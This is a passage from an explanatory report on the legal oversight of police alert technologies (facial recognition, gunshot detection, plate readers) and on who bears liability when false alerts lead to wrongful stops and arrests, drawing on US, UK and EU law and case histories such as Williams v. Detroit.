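The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, has published guidance on live facial recognition. It covers matters such as who can authorize a deployment and whom police can put on a watchlist, and it leaves an officer to decide whether to approach someone. Police must have regard to this guidance but can depart from it for a good reason. The government has promised a dedicated facial recognition law as part of its Police Reform Bill. Until such a law is in force, British police do not need a court's permission for a live deployment.

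### The United States

No comparable federal law governs how American city police oversee automated alerts. The White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, but it binds only federal agencies. The memorandum gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, but its own chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

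The memorandum could cover the Border Patrol's software for spotting suspicious journeys, unless an exemption for national security systems applies. The memorandum does not bind a county deputy who stops a driver after a tip from that software.

New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, take public comments and undergo annual audits by its inspector general. The city council strengthened the Act in 2025, and the NYPD revised its ShotSpotter policy in February 2026 to comply with one of the amendments, Local Law 56. The policy describes who can see the data, how long the sensors keep it and how the department's technology bureau can audit searches. It sets no accuracy standard for the alerts or the reviewers.

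The policy's section on unequal effects is also thin. It mainly covers the low risk that the microphones will pick up voices and how the company chooses sensor locations, and it gives no figures on the people officers stop after an alert. According to one sentence, safeguards have dealt with the risks of the department's "UAS" (drones), so the text was probably copied from another policy. A disclosure law can expose such a mistake, but it does not ensure that anyone properly analyses the effects of gunshot alerts.

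Unlike the POST Act, surveillance ordinances in cities such as Oakland and Seattle require police to get the city council's approval before acquiring most surveillance technology. The council can refuse or set conditions. San Francisco went further in 2019 and banned city departments from using facial recognition, but in 2024 voters loosened the city's approval rules for police technology.

Some states have more specific rules on how police may use a match or an alert.

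| State | Technology | Main requirements | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Facial recognition by state and local agencies | Operational testing before use, trained human review of important decisions, and usually a warrant for live identification | July 2021 |
| Maryland | Facial recognition by police | No live identification, and no arrest based on a match alone | October 2024 |
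| Virginia | Number-plate readers | An alert alone does not justify a stop. The officer must check the plate or vehicle against the list, or have independent grounds | July 2025 |

Courts are the main outside check on these state rules, usually after someone has challenged a stop, an arrest or a piece of evidence.

Virginia's rule might have prevented San Francisco police from stopping Denise Green at gunpoint after a camera misread one character of her license plate. It would not have helped Brian Hofer, whose rental car was still listed as stolen after police had recovered it. Maryland's law would not have helped the students at Kenwood High School, because the software there detected guns, not faces.

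### Western Australia's rule on arrests

Police in Western Australia follow a similar rule for live facial recognition. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, so officers have to establish who the person is and whether there are grounds to arrest them. None of the false alerts in the 2026 trial led to an arrest, which is consistent with the rule.

The rule does not prevent the conversation, which may be harmless or frightening depending on how the officer behaves. At Kenwood and in San Francisco, officers drew guns and used handcuffs while they were still checking whether the alert was correct. Virginia's rule is more useful in such cases because it requires a check before the stop.

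### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argues that many policies calling for people to oversee these algorithms make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and some tried to define meaningful human involvement.

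Green argues that the policies give false reassurance because research shows that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting the algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial system because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When that person fails, the blame falls on them instead of on the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

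The British government's response to biased search software fits the second step well. After testers found racial bias in the Police National Database's software, the government said in its guide that forces had been reminded of the "long-standing manual safeguards", under which trained operators and investigators check each match. These checks may have prevented some wrongful arrests, but the government did not report how many errors they catch, and police kept using the software.

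The first step in Green's argument is too broad a claim about alerts. Reviewers catch errors, as they did at Kenwood, and even a mediocre reviewer is useful when many alerts are false. The argument is stronger where the software is usually right.

Green's argument about legitimacy also depends on whether a city would buy the system without an oversight rule. If it would not, the promise of human review has helped to bring in something harmful, but if the city would buy it anyway, dropping the rule would leave residents with less protection. Supporters of oversight tend to assume the latter, though neither case is likely to hold everywhere.

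### Institutional review

Green proposes keeping people involved in decisions but moving the main responsibility from the person using the software to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

The Kenwood case supports this approach, because armed police came even though the reviewers had made the right decision. A council or school board could have asked beforehand what would happen if a principal missed a cancellation.

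Oakland's and Seattle's ordinances already require a public decision before purchase, though mostly without evidence about the human reviewers. Article 27 of the AI Act is closer to Green's proposal in one respect, because a public body must describe its oversight measures in its assessment and send the results to the market surveillance authority. But the body does not have to wait for approval or prove that the measures work.

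Green's own objection also applies to institutional review. A council can approve a flawed system after a hearing where nobody understood the error rates, and the police can then defend the system by pointing to the vote. Review is more useful if the council can see test results and has the power to refuse.

### Proof before deployment

Before relying on its reviewers, an agency could test them on alerts with known answers. Washington's facial recognition law requires a test of the software in real conditions, but this would test the software and its reviewers together.

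Suppose a system issues F false alerts and T correct ones, and review stops a share q of the false alerts and a share r of the correct ones. With C_false and C_miss again standing for the costs of a false alert and a missed event, review reduces harm only when

q × F × C_false > r × T × C_miss

This could serve as a working definition of the "effective" oversight that Article 14 requires. The Met's 2026 record has 17 false alerts and about 2,863 other alerts. If officers stopped 80 percent of the false ones and mistakenly dismissed only 1 percent of the rest, they would prevent about 14 wrongful approaches but let about 29 wanted people go. Review would then be worthwhile if a wrongful approach was more than about twice as bad as a missed suspect. The force or its overseers would have to say openly whether they think it is.

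Such a test needs many cases. If reviewers dismissed 1 of 100 correct matches, the true share could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. At that rate, the same officers would miss about 143 wanted people. Planted alerts can supply enough false matches for a test, but the force would also need several thousand correct matches to measure a low rate of wrong dismissals accurately. A test with volunteers in a quiet room would overestimate how well officers perform beside a busy road.

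These difficulties are a reason to repeat the test once the system is in use rather than skip it. Article 14 already requires oversight to be effective, and a provider or police force without measurements would struggle to show that its oversight meets this requirement.

### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 also addresses the weakness that Green describes by obliging providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what this duty requires and whether it is enforceable. To their knowledge, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

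Laux and Ruschemeier find that Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the duty to address automation bias, the tendency to follow software blindly, only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions, which can also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent and trained overseers but does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers have to address the causes they control. That seems right for a gunshot detection centre or a police control room, where a warning in the manual will do little to help tired staff with too many alerts.

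Many providers may decide that a warning about automation bias is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and they think providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. Warnings do not always work, since people in one face-matching experiment followed labels that the researchers had told them to ignore.

Proving a violation would be hard. A single wrong decision can have many causes, and a reviewer who accepts every alert may have seen no false ones. If 95 percent of alerts are correct, a perfect reviewer who sees 20 alerts will accept all 20 about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). With 100 alerts, that chance falls to 0.6 percent, so accepting all of them would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

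Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and check decision times for signs of inattention. A reviewer who approves matches after half a second each has probably not compared the faces. But the minimum log that Article 12 requires for facial recognition does not include how long each reviewer took, so the expert may not have this evidence unless the provider records more.

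They also point out that Article 14 names only the error of relying too much on a system's output. A provider worried about fines might design a system that encourages people to reject its output too often. A reviewer could then dismiss an alert about a real gunshot, or an officer could let a dangerous suspect walk past. The law may have accepted that risk to keep decisions in human hands, but the victims of a missed event would suffer the consequences.

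Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best approach, and is close to what Green asks for. But Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators will impose such an expensive requirement on every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist of causes and remedies instead. A checklist would be cheaper, but a police force could complete it without finding out how many false alerts its own reviewers let through.

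## Who answers for harm caused by an alert

A person whom police wrongly stop after an alert could sue the officer, the reviewer who passed the alert on, the police force or city, or the provider. Each can usually blame another. The officer can say they relied on the reviewer, the reviewer that they only gave an opinion, the city that it left the decision to its officers, and the provider that people were supposed to check its tool's results. Courts have tested these defences mostly in the United States, and often in cases about facial recognition searches rather than live alerts.

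### The officer

The officer makes the last decision before police detain or hurt anyone. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime, to stop someone briefly. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard.

A federal appeals court considered in 2020 whether a gunshot alert can give police reasonable suspicion. Terrill Rickmon was a passenger in a car leaving North Ellis Street in Peoria, Illinois, at 4:45 one morning in July 2018. ShotSpotter had reported two shots there about five minutes earlier, then three more. The dispatcher had also said that several cars were leaving and a man was running away. Officer Travis Ellefritz stopped the car, the only one he saw on the street, and found a gun under Rickmon's seat. Rickmon's criminal record barred him from having a gun, and he asked the court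 to exclude the one Ellefritz found as evidence.

In *United States v. Rickmon*, Flaum (2020) wrote for the two judges who upheld the stop. He compared a ShotSpotter alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that a single alert could justify a stop. Here, though, emergency calls supported the alerts, there was no other traffic at that hour, and Officer Ellefritz had often answered reports of gunfire there. The judges counted only what he knew at the time, so the government could not rely on a further call about five cars leaving, which the dispatcher had not passed on.

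Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because nothing connected the shots to this car. The caller had reported a man on foot, and Ellefritz admitted that he would have stopped any car he saw. Rickmon had been shot in the leg, and nobody suggested that he had fired the shots.

The court did not decide how reliable ShotSpotter is. Rickmon had complained that Peoria's police kept no records of false alerts, but he did not pursue the point. It matters because

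chance that the shooter is in the car = precision × chance that the shooter is in the car if there was gunfire

If the last figure is one in three, the chance of finding the shooter in the car would be between 4 and 32 percent, because New York's precision in June 2023 was between 13 and 95 percent. Courts set no percentage for reasonable suspicion, but a stop with a 4 percent chance of finding the shooter is very different from one with a 32 percent chance.

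Wisconsin's Supreme Court also upheld a stop after a gunshot alert, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). Three justices reasoned that police need less suspicion when the suspected crime is more serious, while three others gave the alert no special weight. The first view is risky because every gunshot alert reports a serious crime, whether or not anyone fired a gun. A firework misclassified as gunfire would also lower the standard for stopping people nearby.

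The law review article *Bang!* argues that judges tend to defer to the police in these cases when a stop was brief and the officer's hunch proved correct. Judges also see an unrepresentative set of stops, because a person whom police search and send home has no evidence to exclude and has to sue for damages instead.

Denise Green sued after San Francisco police stopped her at gunpoint over a misread number plate. The city accepted that an unverified plate match alone cannot justify a stop. Writing for the appeals court in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, Sessions (2014) explained that the police trained officers to verify matches but had no policy on whether the officer with the camera or the one making the stop should do it. Sergeant Ja Han Kim had waited behind Green's car at a red light with a clear view of her plate. He admitted that reading the whole plate would have removed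 his grounds for stopping her. The court held that a jury could find the stop, the handcuffs and the guns unlawful, and sent the case back to the lower court.

British courts apply a similar rule, from a terrorism case in Northern Ireland. A constable arrested Gerard O'Hara after a superior told him in a briefing that O'Hara had been involved in a murder. *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (Goff, Mustill and colleagues, 1996) upheld the arrest because the trial judge could infer that the briefing had included enough detail, but rejected the argument that an order is enough by itself. According to Magrath (1996), in *Officer had reasonable grounds for arrest of suspect*, the arresting officer needs to have heard some basis for the order, such as an informer's report. A colleague's evidence, however good, does not make the arrest lawful if the arresting officer knows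 nothing about it.

An officer who has compared the two faces in a facial recognition alert therefore has some basis for suspicion, and a much stronger one than an officer who hears only "confirmed match, arrest him" over the radio. *O'Hara* does not settle how much weight the software's result deserves, since the case was about what one officer had told another.

Even an American officer who broke these rules may not have to pay damages. Qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time, meaning a reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. For alerts, the result depends on how broadly a court describes the right. In Green's case, the court asked whether police could hold a cooperative driver at gunpoint without a specific reason to think her dangerous, and earlier cases had already established that they could not.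 It refused Kim immunity at that stage and left the disputed facts to a jury. If the court had required an earlier ruling about plate cameras, Green might well have lost, because the technology was new.

### The reviewer

A reviewer decides whether an alert goes any further, but none of the lawsuits described here ended with a reviewer paying damages. To succeed, a harmed person would have to show that the reviewer owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused the harm. Causation is probably the hardest to prove because the officer makes a separate decision afterwards. In the United States, a reviewer who listens to sound clips for a private company may have a further defence, because Section 1983, the civil rights statute behind most of these lawsuits, covers only people acting under state authority. If a reviewer were liable, the employer would normally pay.

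The victim of a missed event has an even weaker claim. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of negligence in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). Joanna Michael made an emergency call to say that her former partner was threatening to kill her. The call reached a neighbouring force, whose summary for South Wales Police left out the threat, and South Wales Police gave the case a lower priority. Her former partner killed her before officers arrived. Most of the judges held that the police had owed her no duty of care, though her family could still pursue a human rights claim.

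A police force or its provider therefore faces some legal risk over a false alert but very little over a missed one. Contracts such as New York's create the opposite incentive, because they penalize missed shootings but not false alerts.

### The police force or city

Under section 1983, a city is not automatically liable for what its officers do, even though it chooses the alert system, writes the policy and trains them. Since the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *Monell*, the harmed person has had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent, which roughly means that it ignored an obvious risk. Proving deliberate indifference usually takes a pattern of earlier violations, so it is hardest for the first people harmed by a new system.

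Unlike an officer, a city cannot claim qualified immunity, which makes it easier to sue in that respect. The appeals court revived Green's claims against both San Francisco and Kim. It found that the lower court had dismissed the claim against the city too early, but did not decide whether the missing policy made the city liable.

In Britain, the chief constable is liable for wrongful acts that officers commit on duty, and the police have to justify a detention once someone challenges it. Britain has no equivalent of qualified immunity.

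European data protection law adds duties for the controller, the body that decides why and how to use people's data. For a facial recognition alert, this is normally the police force, even if a company runs the software. Under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, the force must be able to demonstrate that it complied with the rules. It must also notify recipients without delay if it has sent them incorrect personal data, for example if officers have received a wanted man's name with a passer-by's picture. People can claim compensation for financial loss and for harm such as distress.

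These duties offer much less protection to someone stopped after a gunshot alert. A location and a sound clip contain no personal data unless police can link them to a person, and the stop may be over before they can.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, says in its summary *Williams v. City of Detroit* that this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match. Police were looking for someone who had stolen watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a search with a blurry still from the shop's camera, and the software returned Williams's expired driving licence. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on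 the same footage then picked him out of a photo line-up.

Williams sued the detective for omitting from the warrant application facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak both identifications were. He also sued the city for having no policy on facial recognition and for failing to train its officers. The parties settled in June 2024. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that Detroit paid him $300,000. The city did not admit liability.

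The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Under its most important term, police can no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition lead and a line-up identification. They also need independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone data. They cannot hold a line-up until they have an independent reason to suspect the person.

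A witness's identification adds little evidence when software has already selected the suspect for looking like the culprit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lead has a 25 percent chance of being right and that a witness picks the real culprit 60 percent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, an identification is six times as likely when the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt from 25 to 67 percent. If the innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit and the witness would pick them 40 percent of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt only to 33 percent.

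The agreement also limits searches to serious violent crimes and home invasions, and bans facial recognition on live or recorded video, though police can search with a still taken from one. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists further terms:

- Two supervisors must approve a warrant request.
- Witnesses see one photograph at a time, never the one the software found, and nobody may tell them about the match.
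- If anyone is charged, prosecutors receive a report on the quality of the image and on how many other photographs of the same person the search failed to return.

That last number could help a defence lawyer. If the database holds five pictures of a man and the software matched only one, the other four are a reason to doubt the match.

Detroit also had to audit past cases, from February 2017 to August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any arrest or warrant based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, but only the parties can ask it to, so anyone else arrested in breach of the new rules would need their own legal claim.

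### Wrongful-arrest claims since the settlement

Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after arresting Williams they had introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs. Three people signed off on the match that led police to arrest Porcha Woodruff in February 2023.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Detective LaShauntia Oliver requested a search with a picture of a woman from petrol station footage after a man reported a carjacking. The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. The victim picked an eight-year-old photograph of her from a line-up. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant. Police also had another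 lead, because a man they had caught driving the stolen car had identified the woman in a picture as a Facebook friend called Trinidad.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police came for her. Oliver realized at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the footage but, as at Kenwood, calling off the response was much harder than recognizing the mistake. Oliver believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. She could not reach the prosecutor's office, and the magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff was released that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges stood for another 19 days.

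In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective, Oliver, on every claim. She found that Woodruff had not shown that Oliver lacked probable cause, and that Oliver had not been aware of evidence that ruled Woodruff out (Insurance Journal, 2025). The city had left the case by agreement in November 2024, so the ruling left Woodruff with no defendant from whom to collect damages. Her lawyer said that she would appeal and that Detroit had earlier offered to settle.

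Under the Williams agreement, police could not have requested Woodruff's warrant based on the match and the line-up alone. But the agreement came 16 months too late to apply to her case, and breaking a police policy is not in itself a constitutional violation. A city can therefore ban a practice as too dangerous without its officers being liable for having used it.

Another drawback of settlements is that they can leave qualified immunity undecided. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes a different Detroit case, in which the detective claimed that immunity. The defendants withdrew their motion, and the parties settled in August 2024 without a ruling on immunity. The plaintiff gets paid sooner, but an officer in a later case can still argue that no court has clearly established the law.

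A newer case may produce a ruling. In June 2026, Robert Dillon sued over his August 2024 arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home (ACLU, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*). Police had searched with a grainy picture of the suspect. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the warrant application left out that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away, and that a search of number-plate records had not found Dillon's car nearby. The magistrate should have had the chance to consider this evidence, even though it did not prove his innocence.

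Dillon is suing the investigating officer personally, the city, and the sheriff in his official role. Dillon's claims remain allegations. The sheriff had earlier said that he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause, according to Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*. The remark could help Dillon show that police knew the risk, but it could also help the sheriff show that his office did not approve of such arrests.

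CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In one, a North Carolina man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*.

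Winning in court does not guarantee much money either. Texas deputies stopped Alek Schott after a tip about his travel pattern. He won his case against the county and received $76.

### The provider

The provider builds the software, often sets the threshold and sometimes employs the reviewers, but its contract with the city usually limits its liability. The contract typically disclaims any promise to detect every event or avoid every false alert, and it caps damages, often at the fees paid. Under an indemnity clause, one party agrees to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. If the city indemnifies the provider, taxpayers pay for the provider's mistakes.

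A person stopped in the street because of an alert has not signed the vendor's contract, so a disclaimer in it cannot by itself take away their claim. But they still need a law that gives them one. American product liability law developed around physical injury and property damage, so it is poorly suited to harm such as an hour in handcuffs. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all.

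Regulators can act against a provider that exaggerates. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about its security scanners, which schools use to look for weapons. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student in October 2022. The school then raised the sensitivity, and about half of the alerts were false. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about accuracy and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

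The settlement included no fine and no compensation for the injured student. The Commission's case was about deceiving customers, so the remedy went to them. Such a case can still indirectly help people who aren't customers, because a school that knows the real error rate may not buy the scanner or may staff the entrance differently.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including software, that are placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the provider was careless. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. The provider cannot use a disclaimer to avoid liability, and it owes the injured person the same amount even if someone else, such as a police officer,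 also contributed to the harm.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Under its preamble, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough on its own. After a false weapon alert, a man could claim compensation if an officer broke his wrist or if he developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but not if police merely detained and embarrassed him.

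The other limit is the meaning of "defective". A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since any workable threshold produces some false alerts, one false alert is weak evidence of a defect. A claimant would have a stronger case if the system performed worse than the provider had promised, or if the alert did not show how uncertain it was, but would need good logs to prove either.

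### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In one of her examples, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared to fly the aircraft by hand.

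The police cases fit this idea only in part. Kim was the nearest person in Green's case, but he had real control because he could have read the plate at the red light. Blaming him is reasonable as long as it does not excuse a police department that never decided whose job it was to check. Oliver fits Elish's description better. Many people had approved the match or the warrant, and she was the only defendant left when the judge ruled, although the judge cleared her.

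Officers also rarely pay even when they lose. *Police Indemnification* (2014), Joanna Schwartz's study of 44 of the largest US police jurisdictions, found that officers paid 0.02 percent of the more than $730 million that people recovered in civil rights cases between 2006 and 2011. Governments paid practically all of the rest. Officers' careers do not always suffer either. The officer who investigated Dillon became a corporal less than four months after the arrest, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

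In these cases the person whom police wrongly arrested or stopped usually suffers the harm, and the officer is mostly a defendant in name only. Each approval makes this more likely, because it gives the next person a reason to believe that they acted properly. Elish's idea may describe public blame better than legal liability. It would fit liability better if cities stopped paying the damages awarded against officers, as some reformers favour, because officers would then pay personally for errors that began with the software or a missing policy.

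| Actor | What they control | Main duty | What a harmed person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Whether to stop, search, arrest or use force | Have their own reasonable grounds, and use no more force than the situation justifies | Exclusion of evidence if charged. Damages, unless qualified immunity applies in the United States |
| Reviewer | Whether the alert goes further, and sometimes how certain it sounds | Take care in checking it, though whether they owe this to outsiders is unsettled | Rarely anything from the reviewer. Possibly damages from the employer |
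| Police force or city | Choice of system, policy, training and records | In the United States, avoid policies or training failures that cause violations. In Europe, also handle personal data lawfully and correct errors | Damages or a settlement, sometimes with changes to policy. In Europe, also compensation for misuse of data |
| Provider | Software, often the threshold, and sometimes the reviewers | Make truthful claims and, in the EU, supply a product that is not defective | In the United States, little so far. In the EU, compensation for injury from newer products, but not for a wrongful stop alone |
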